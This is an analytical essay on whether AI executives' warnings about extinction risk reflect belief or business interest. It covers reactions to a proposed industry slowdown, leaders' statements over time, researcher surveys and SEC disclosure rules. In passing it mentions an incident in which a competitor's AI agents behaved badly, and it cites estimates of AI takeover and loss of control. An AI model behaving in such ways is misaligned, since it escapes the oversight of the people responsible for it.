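Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed within hours. Nadella also replied, but with more conditions. He said that AI was not worth pursuing unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control, and he backed deliberate pacing, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026) reported that he also supported Amodei's embedded evaluators. But he wanted access to AI to be wider, businesses to control their own data, and more than a few companies to have a say in how the technology is governed.

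This contrasts sharply with his calm in June 2023. His conditions suit Microsoft, which sells other companies' models to businesses and would not want three or four laboratories to set the rules among themselves. In December he published an essay advising firms to ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" before they choose a model, and argued that AI was already capable enough for much office work (Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*). If he is right, Microsoft has less to lose than the laboratories from slower progress at the frontier.

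Huang was the one who opposed slowing down. On 15 September he and Amodei both spoke in public about the pace of development, and Huang's advice was "Run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He gave his estimate of zero in the CBS interview within days, and on 24 September he said that fears of extinction were "not grounded on science", according to Ruberry.

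A few weeks earlier Huang had been milder, telling companies to pause or pace their work if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). When President Trump telephoned him on stage at a conference and called fear of AI a hoax, Huang said the president "saw through" the doomsaying, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*. Dina notes that Huang did not use the word "hoax" himself.

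Both of Huang's positions fit Nvidia's interest. If one company pauses because it has lost control of its own models, Nvidia loses a few orders at most, and that company's rivals may buy the chips instead. A slowdown by all the large laboratories together is a much bigger threat. If Dina's August date is right, Huang hardened his position just as that threat became real. But the change was partly one of emphasis, because he also told CBS that the industry should go "not faster than we should", a remark that Hong quotes but few headlines mentioned.

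Meta was not among the four laboratories that endorsed the slowdown on 12 September. The clearest statement on the subject from anyone at Meta was still Zhao's comment from July, which he made in a personal capacity.

On 23 September, Altman attended a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI. By then, according to the Associated Press, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had "sketched alarming scenarios" in essays, social media posts and speeches to the UN (ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)). The Security Council doesn't invest in AI companies or license models, so neither the product-promotion account nor the regulatory-advantage account easily explains why they would take their warnings there. However, a speech at the UN also reaches voters and investors at home.

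The table sets each reply beside the company's position.

| Company | Position in September 2026 | Shares | Reply to Amodei | Does its position predict the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ahead in business customers | Listed on 19 November | Made the proposal | Yes, as the leader |
| OpenAI | Close behind | Listing expected | Altman agreed | Unclear: it would keep its place, but so would Anthropic |
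| Google DeepMind | Near the front, with a wealthy parent | Parent long listed | Hassabis agreed | No: a long, costly race should favour it |
| SpaceX | Behind | Planned a 2026 listing | Musk agreed | Only if companies catching up are exempt |
| Microsoft | Behind with its own models, sells others' | Long listed | Nadella agreed, with conditions | Mostly |
| Meta | Behind | Long listed | Not among the early supporters | Unclear |
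| Nvidia | Supplies all the others | Long listed | Huang refused | Yes |

Competitive position clearly predicts the two replies at the extremes, Amodei's and Huang's. It wrongly predicts Hassabis's reply, and its predictions for Altman and Musk depend on details that Amodei's essay left open. A limit on all frontier companies would keep SpaceX behind its rivals, while a limit only on models that advance the frontier would let it catch up. Each leader could support "a slowdown" while picturing the version that suited his company, which may be why four rivals agreed so quickly.

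The alarm they shared over the Hugging Face attack is a simpler explanation, and it covers Hassabis as well.

### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and its shares began trading on 19 November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. The company's market value was roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day.

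The prediction about investors fits this case fairly well. Amodei spent the two months before the sale describing AI that was improving at frightening speed, and the worst behaviour he described in his essay was by a competitor's agents. But he also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. A chief executive who only wanted to look powerful and in control would have left that out.

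The sale also shows that such warnings don't scare off enough investors to matter. But it can't show that the warnings attracted anyone, because Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast, which was reason enough to buy the shares.

### The second essay

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a federal law should include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. He also announced what Anthropic had done without such a law.

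*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next models from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from improving models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others, including several of the most senior, were moving. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if he wasn't satisfied by January.

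Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay halved its lead. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for its latest model's gains, so at least one close rival was not waiting.

Anthropic also pledged to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving future models. A company that trained four such models in a year would spend 56 days without its newest model for that work, though it could keep using the previous one. The delay is short, but it applies only to the company in front. If Congress wrote the rule in that form, followers could ignore it until they caught up, so a leader trying to protect its lead would have designed a different rule.

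Other proposals in the essay do protect the lead, at least against China. Amodei again supported both cooperation with Beijing and strict export controls, and he backed three bills on chips (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". People with no AI company to protect disagreed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate with China. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead over China allows.

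That difference in years determines whether safety conflicts with Anthropic's interests. It doesn't if a year or two is enough, because American companies can then slow down together and stay ahead, but it does if many years are needed. Amodei holds the view under which his company gives up least. He may also be right, and Lifland's estimate is a judgement about unsolved research too.

### Who gains, and what they did next

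In response to the September essay, Karpf argued that Anthropic was asking for a slower race while winning it. He pointed to the company's two consecutive profitable quarters and its talk of a $30 trillion market. Karpf thought Amodei meant what he said, which he did not think of Altman or Musk. But he thought Amodei's concern came second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and he expected Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they got in the company's way.

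He was right about the listing, which went ahead on schedule. The forecast about revision has not come true so far. Anthropic delayed a model, held back releases and added a rule that binds only leaders. But it announced the delay eleven days after the share sale, and announcing it eleven days before would have been much stronger evidence. Investors don't seem to have minded. The shares fell below the offer price within a week of the listing, but Fortune reported that by 4 December they were about 45 percent above it. Too many things move a share price in a week to credit the essay with the rise, but the rise suggests that the delay cost Anthropic less than "very substantial" implies.

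The Associated Press suggested in late September that the companies might gain politically before the midterm elections and financially from their coming listings. Experts told it that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from existing dangers, such as AI in weapons.

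If Amodei's purpose had been to raise money from the listing, he could have stopped once Anthropic had it. Instead he asked for a stricter law. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that states should be free in most areas to go further than a federal bill, and that obeying the bill should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. This is hard to reconcile with Huang's charge that the laboratories want relief from existing laws, although Amodei did ask for help on antitrust. The weaker part of the Associated Press's answer, about setting the terms, is more plausible, because three of Amodei's five principles would require rivals to do things that Anthropic already does.

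David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blamed the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". His more serious objection was that the companies were free to slow down without any law. Events have partly supported him, since OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models by late September, according to its spokesperson, and Anthropic's delay followed. Each company acted alone, although Axios had reported in July that no single laboratory could risk doing so.

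But these pauses were either weeks long or of unstated length, and Google DeepMind's progress over the same period shows why they may not last. If a company gives up half of a three-month lead and its rivals carry on, a second delay of the same length leaves it with no lead. Sacks's objection is a good argument against the claim that voluntary restraint is impossible, but a much weaker one against the claim that it won't be enough.

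Drawing on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, Cowen argued that Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe the world would be better off if their own company won, because none of them trusts the others with very powerful AI. On this account, they worry about safety but worry more about somebody else building such AI first. Cowen thought sincerity was the wrong question and that the "real variable to watch" was spending on computing power, which was still rising during the talk of a pause.

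Parts of Amodei's second essay seem to confirm Cowen's view. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example for the industry "works better if you are the leading company", and admitted that being ahead also speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz objects that, by Amodei's own account, the example still works from second place, so the strategy doesn't require Anthropic to lead. If he is right, Amodei's wish to lead anyway is the behavior Cowen expects of a chief executive.

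Anthropic's spending also supports Cowen. The company told investors about its enormous commitments to buy computing power six weeks after its chief executive had called for a slowdown, and the steps he announced in November concern when the company trains, releases and uses its models rather than how many chips it pays for. Only the six-week delay doesn't fit Cowen's view, because a chief executive who cared most about winning would not give a rival six weeks. Spending on computing power is also an imprecise measure. The same chips train new models, answer customers and run safety experiments, and companies sign the contracts years ahead, so spending could keep rising for some time after a sincere decision to slow down. The share of its chips that each company uses to train more capable models would be a much better test.

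## What leaders said before they had a company to protect, and after they left one

Amodei and Huang run different businesses, but they also differ in temperament, training and what they believed about AI before either had much to gain from the debate over its risks. Comparing them can't show which difference explains what they say. Following one person over time gives stronger evidence, because temperament and early beliefs stay roughly fixed while the business changes. Altman was worried about AI before OpenAI existed, and he has since helped lead it as a nonprofit, a company that capped its investors' profits, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

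The weakness of this method is that AI changed over the same years. In 2015 no program could write a coherent page of text. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Todd (2026) checked forecasts against the last 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that professional forecasters, the public and AI researchers had all expected too little, while company leaders had mostly expected slightly too much.

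### Altman and OpenAI, 2015 to 2026

Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, when he published *Machine intelligence, part 1* in February 2015. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear than superhuman AI but unlikely to kill everyone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his description of a machine that "doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out in pursuit of some other goal rather than from malice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for more than a decade, had already made nearly the same point in similar words, so Altman was probably repeating an argument he had read and found convincing.

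Within days, Altman published a second post asking governments to regulate the technology, ideally in a way that would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up the good ones. A LessWrong page called *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts* reproduces both posts. Altman did not yet have a laboratory, although a critic could see the request as an early case of seeking regulatory advantage, since anyone who starts a laboratory will count himself among the good guys.

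In his best-known line on the subject, Sam Altman joked to an audience in June 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that he also said in that interview that he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research if he were president, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. People who quote the joke usually leave out both details. Altman therefore had some financial interest in the subject even then, though a stake in one safety start-up is a weak motive for predicting the end of the world.

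The table sets his later statements beside OpenAI's form and finances.

| Date | What Altman said | OpenAI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Did not exist |
| June 2015 | AI will probably end the world, after some great companies | Being planned |
| December 2015 | Many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor | New nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges |
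| January 2023 | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" | Capped-profit company; Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment that month |
| November 2023 | Doesn't think everyone will go extinct; expects "the best world ever" | Capped-profit company with revenue of more than $1 billion a year |
| September 2024 | *The Intelligence Age* mentions upheaval in the labour market but not extinction | Nine days from raising $6.6 billion at a value of $157 billion |
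| June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* asks for safety problems to be solved and expects a fairly smooth transition | Valued at $300 billion and negotiating a new legal structure |
| September to November 2026 | Backs a slowdown and industry-wide limits | Public benefit corporation since October 2025, preparing to list |

Altman's tone first softened in December 2015, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with nothing to sell. Musk, its other co-chair, told the journalist Steven Levy that "we want AI to be widespread." Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes the interview and argues that this plan was a terrible idea if AI was as dangerous as the founders believed. It compares the plan to posting instructions for a home-made nuclear bomb to every household. Altman's new optimism suited the plan, but he may also have become more hopeful because he thought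 he had found a solution.

OpenAI's need for money does not explain the later changes. Altman spoke of "lights out" in the month of the Microsoft deal, but left extinction out of an essay published nine days before a more public fundraising round. If such warnings were meant to promote the product, we would expect one both times.

Regulation explains the 2024 essay better. When it appeared on 23 September, Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign California's SB 1047. OpenAI wanted him to veto the bill, and he did so six days later. If Altman had repeated that AI might kill everyone, he would have helped the bill's supporters. In the companion essay to his compilation, published in The Obsolete Newsletter that December, Lovely suggested that fear of regulation might be the strongest of several pressures that had made the founders play down extinction as their companies grew. The other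 pressures came from investors, lawyers and, at DeepMind, the new owner. He also acknowledged that the founders might have changed their minds.

One of Lovely's readers suggested that Altman hyped the danger to get support for OpenAI and stopped once that became more profitable. Lovely largely accepted that this was possible. But he guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015, because Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argues that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity, had come out the year before.

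Neither version predicted what happened in 2026. OpenAI had more investors, more lawyers and more to lose from regulation than in 2024, yet Altman became more alarmed. In November, according to Mills, he called his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. The reader's theory can account for this by assuming a second change of strategy, but it explains little if it needs a new motive each time the tone changes.

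Altman's position may also have moved less than it seems. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent can honestly say he doesn't think everyone will go extinct. In his softer years, Altman mostly stopped bringing the subject up. He came closest to denying the risk in a Fox News interview in late 2024. Asked about AI telling humans they were no longer in charge, he replied that things didn't seem to him to be heading that way.

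### Amodei and Musk

Amodei's record starts earlier. In the fullest account of it, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) points to a 62-page transcript dated 27 October 2013. In it, Amodei, Yudkowsky and others argue about strategy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's nonprofit. Amodei was then a biophysicist with no job in the technology industry.

By July 2017 he worked at OpenAI, where he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that its safety team was him and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. He feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and hoped to persuade them to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who pitched OpenAI's executives on a coalition of labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander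 quotes, Greg Brockman kept responding by asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

This counts against the suspicion that Amodei began to favour coordination only when Anthropic took the lead. His September 2026 plan, in which companies first adopt common standards and governments later reach agreements, closely resembles what Hedley presented nine years earlier. The timing of his support for a slowdown is also less suspicious than it looked. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that he and Hassabis both favoured a slower pace in a conversation at the World Economic Forum, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. They spoke in January, about three months before Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers.

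Amodei's tone has still varied. In October 2024, when Anthropic depended on billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of about 14,000 words on how good a world with powerful AI could be. Lovely reports that Amodei wrote it partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer", and found it notable that even he was changing his emphasis. By early 2026, Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at about 25 percent.

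Altman's and Amodei's optimistic essays appeared within three weeks of each other, and both men sounded much more worried by 2026. Anthropic had told Newsom that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, so wanting to stop the bill can't explain Amodei's essay, even if it explains Altman's. A more plausible explanation is something the two companies shared, perhaps the general mood in the industry or in Washington, or what their newest models could do.

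Musk was running Tesla and SpaceX when he began warning about AI in 2014, and fear of intelligent machines did not help him sell cars or rockets. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records that he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. At the time, Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Grants to academics were not going to stop Google, so Merchant's objection that Musk wanted Google slowed down does not explain the gift very well.

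But Google does seem to have influenced which dangers Musk talked about. He has held the same belief for twelve years, but at each point the AI he has treated as most dangerous has belonged to someone else. He worried about Google's AI when Google led, and when OpenAI led, he signed a letter that would have halted its progress. In September 2026, his evidence came from people at two competitors. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes him saying that when people from Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them".

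### People who left, and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies most modern AI, resigned from Google in May 2023. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it would affect the company, which he thought had behaved responsibly. He had become afraid some months earlier, after seeing what the latest language models could do, so leaving Google freed him to talk about a fear he already had. Since then, his estimates of the chance of catastrophe have ranged from 10 to 50 percent. His case suggests that an employer can affect what people say about risk even when it doesn't change their views, and that silence from company leaders is poor evidence that they are calm.

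Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, worried about AI before he joined OpenAI, while he was there and after he left in 2021 to found a research nonprofit. Several lists give his estimate of doom as 50 percent, but that figure is for some kind of irreversible disaster soon after AI reaches human level. In a breakdown he wrote in April 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. In September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

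Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he believed that refusing would cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. Jacob Coxon, the engineer whose resignation preceded Amodei's September essay, probably gave up millions of dollars. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He complained that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of what it was doing (Chivers 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*).

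None of these people can be accused of promoting a former employer's product. Christiano and Kokotajlo do have new interests, because they founded organisations that depend on donors who worry about AI, but both could have earned far more by staying. The bigger problem is that these people are not a fair sample. News outlets report on researchers who leave a laboratory out of fear about AI but not on those who leave for ordinary reasons, and nobody has counted either group.

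Yann LeCun is a useful case because he changed employers and remained unworried about AI risk. By Lovely's account, Zuckerberg had him at the 2014 dinner meant to talk Musk out of his fears about AI, and LeCun spent the next eleven years at Meta dismissing the danger. In 2025 he left to start his own AI company, which Alexander values at $3 billion, and he still says he isn't worried. Meta's advertising business therefore can't be what kept him calm. The reason he gives, that language models are a dead end, does benefit his new company, which is building an alternative to them. But he gave the same reason at Meta while it was spending billions on language models.

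### Researchers and laboratory staff

Surveys cover thousands of people rather than a handful of leaders and famous defectors. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, led a survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2024 edition reached 1,580 people who had presented papers at major conferences. Alexander describes them as mostly academics. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority.

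In the 2023 edition, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for one wording. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent is therefore above the researchers' median that year but close to their mean, which a minority of very worried respondents pulled up.

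O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities at all. They think such questions treat researchers as prophets and hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked each to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, about 11 percent malicious use, 10 percent misuse and 9 percent misinformation. Overall, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks.

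The two surveys can both be right. Someone may put the chance of extinction at one in ten and still worry more about deepfakes, because deepfakes are certain and already here. But together the surveys suggest that many researchers who estimate 10 percent do not treat that risk as the most important fact about their field. Amodei gives a similar number and bases a plan for the world economy on it. The surveys support his estimate much more than the priority he gives it.

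Neither sample is random. O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6 percent, and people with strong opinions are more likely to answer. Both surveys are also old for this subject. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier model development.

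People inside the labs seem even more alarmed. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed their company's strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even when doing so was expensive.

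Some staff have publicly expressed similar fears. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger, at Anthropic, gave a similar estimate but said the risk from current models was low. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include John Schulman, who has worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines, and Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 after complaining that products had taken priority over safety.

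Mills and Coxon both found that executives sounded less frightened than their staff. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints the post in which Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and said that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. This is some of the best evidence against the product-promotion account, because executives who were exaggerating the danger to sell models should sound more frightened than their staff.

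This evidence has limits, because two dozen people are a small share of the staff of two large companies, and most of the staff own shares. OpenAI also said in 2019 that its text generator was too powerful to release, and the claim got great publicity. But that model was not supposed to earn anything. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic needed revenue from new models to cover enormous computing bills. It was also odd to tell shareholders, five days after Anthropic's listing, that the next product might never go on sale.

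### Alexander's argument

In October 2026, Alexander wrote that the promotion, distraction and regulatory-capture explanations were all "clearly false". He argued that experts with no ties to the companies are just as concerned as people inside them, that the leaders who give warnings gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that plots of this kind would be incredibly stupid. He is not neutral, since he helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may destroy humanity, but readers can check his evidence for themselves.

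The first reason holds in a weaker form. Fear of extinction did not originate in corporate marketing departments, since thousands of academics share it to some degree. But "just as concerned" is too strong, given what O'Donovan and colleagues found. Alexander also counts Hinton as unaffiliated, although he worked at Google for ten years before resigning. Academics also have incentives. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, researchers at frontier companies described colleagues and leaders who openly discussed the danger of AI building better AI. Academics described an environment that rewarded scepticism, and one interviewee said that raising the subject might cost them funding.

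The second reason is Alexander's strongest. A fear of AI that dates from 2013 can't have been invented to help a company that didn't exist until 2021, which should end one version of the corporate-plot story. Business may still influence what Amodei says now, because a sincere belief can also be convenient, and a leader can choose when to mention it, how strongly, and whose models to use as the example. As far as anyone can tell, Altman believed much the same things in September 2024 as in January 2023, but he mentioned extinction in only one of those months. Early belief explains well which leaders warn about AI, but a belief that stays the same can't explain why their warnings get louder or softer. The possible explanations for that are the technology, the politics and the business.

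The third reason relies partly on hindsight. Anthropic's share sale suggests that years of warning customers that its product might kill them did the company little harm, although this does sound like a foolish way to sell a product.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that much of the campaign to portray safety warnings as a "psyop" comes from industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated. Their involvement doesn't show whether the warnings are in fact a corporate plot.

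### Founders chosen by their fears

The history also complicates every comparison between companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic exist partly because their founders were afraid. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI grew out of that exchange, and the email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit. Anthropic grew out of Amodei's belief that OpenAI was not careful enough.

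A made-up example shows how much self-selection can distort a comparison. Suppose 1,000 people could start an AI laboratory and 100 of them fear extinction. If 5 percent of the worried people and 1 percent of the others start one, there will be 5 worried founders and 9 unworried ones. If everyone who is worried says so, more than a third of the founders will warn of extinction, compared with a tenth of the original group. An observer might conclude that running a laboratory gives people a reason to warn of extinction, even though nobody in this example changed their view after starting one.

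Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes why people who fear AI are more likely to build it. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), his attack on a later essay by Alexander, summarises their reasoning as the view that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it quickly and use the lead to make it safe before worse people catch up. He is very uncomfortable with this plan and thinks it is the same in practice as an openly nationalist race. Still, it explains how a sincere fear of AI can produce a company that races, raises billions and warns the public all at once, so the racing doesn't prove that the fear is fake.

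Amodei's beliefs can't be fully separated from Anthropic's business model after the founding. His fear of AI's risks led him to help found the company, which needs to stay in front to carry out its plan, and staying in front takes revenue. By 2026, nearly the same kind of slowdown would serve both his commercial interest and his original plan.

A cleaner test would need a lab whose founder leaves and is replaced by an executive with no history of worrying about AI. If the new leader began to warn of extinction within a year or two, the job would be the most likely cause. OpenAI came close to such a change of leadership in November 2023, when its board removed Altman and appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch. But Shear had already spoken publicly about extinction risk, and Altman returned within days.

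## What companies tell investors and regulators about the same risks

Following leaders' statements over time can't fully separate what they believe from what benefits their business, but comparing what two audiences are told around the same time may help. A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe the risks of its business in writing, and investors can sue it over omissions. Its chief executive often talks about the same technology in other settings, to people who mostly can't sue over what is left out.

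### The incentives in securities law

A risk factor is a warning to investors that US law requires in a company's prospectus and annual report. The prospectus is part of form S-1, which a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. The annual report is form 10-K. SEC rules call for a discussion of whatever makes the investment speculative or risky, discourage generic warnings, and require a short summary if the risk factor section exceeds 15 pages.

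The duty covers only material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court told judges in 1988 to weigh probability against size. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of an accident that would halve its value. The expected loss is 0.01 × $500 billion, or $5 billion, and few lawyers would leave that out. A 10 percent chance of human extinction also passes this test easily, but extinction would leave no shareholders to sue. The lawsuits that companies fear concern events that shareholders would survive, such as an accident followed by many new rules.

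A company is most exposed to lawsuits when it leaves a risk out of an S-1. If the document omits a material fact that the rules require, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares. A company is less exposed when it leaves a risk out of a 10-K. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that shareholders can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence, only over silence that makes another statement misleading. Company leaders have no duty to mention risks in a speech.

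Disclosing a risk also gives a company some legal protection. A 1995 law shields a listed company's forecasts if meaningful warnings accompany them. A chief executive giving a speech can rely on the warnings in the 10-K by referring listeners to it, so detailed risk factors make optimistic speeches legally safer. The law excludes initial public offerings, so a company going public has to rely on an older judge-made doctrine, under which specific warnings can stop an optimistic forecast from being misleading. Neither protects a company that describes a problem as a possibility when it knows the problem has already happened. An appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 on roughly that ground, over problems with users' data.

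If companies follow these incentives, their filings should be gloomier than their leaders' speeches, and an S-1 should be gloomier than a 10-K. The incentives don't explain as well why a leader would sound more frightened in public than the company does in its filing.

### What listed companies disclose

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, which suggests many of these warnings are precautionary.

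The researchers then read 444 sentences by hand, from 50 companies that included the ten largest American technology firms. Legal risks, such as new rules and copyright claims, came up most often. The ten technology firms averaged 17 sentences on legal risk and 11 on competition, compared with 8 on harm to society and 2 on reputation (a sentence could count in more than one category). Across all 50 companies, the researchers found no mention of job losses, environmental harm or abilities that could let an AI system cause mass harm.

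The ten firms included Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Alphabet owns Hassabis's laboratory, but its annual report apparently did not mention dangerous capabilities less than two years after he signed the extinction statement. The researchers found sentences by keyword, so they may have missed some.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also noticed that the large technology firms tended to blame harm to society on outsiders who misuse AI, and rarely on their own part in building it. A lawyer would advise this, since admitting a fault in their product helps anyone who sues over it.

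Mentions of AI risk have grown similarly in British companies' annual reports, under different law. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in London. The share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025. Reports published in 2025 mostly cover the 2024 financial year, so the 2025 share is close to the American figure. British shareholders sue over annual reports much less often than American ones do, so fear of lawsuits probably isn't the main cause of the rise in either country. Companies may simply be imitating one another.

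Only 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports discussed AI risk in a way that Jaworski and Sutton class as substantive, meaning that the company described both how the harm would come about and something concrete it was doing in response. They found seven reports in the whole collection that disclosed harm AI had already done. Their model was good at finding risk passages when checked against human labels, but nearly one in five of the passages it marked as risk were false positives, so the 41.2 percent figure may be slightly high.

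Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked beyond annual reports. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies as of 15 December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900, and collected 539 public documents, including AI principles and governance policies. They used a language model, with people checking the results, to record which of 24 risks each company acknowledged. Thirty-two of the largest 100 companies acknowledged none of them.

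The 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the largest 100 named 8.1 risks on average, and the 25 providers of AI infrastructure, such as chips and cloud computing, named 4.7. This is only weak evidence that companies selling models talk about danger more than companies selling chips, because some companies belong to both groups and the standard deviation within each group was about five risks, larger than the 3.4-risk gap between their averages.

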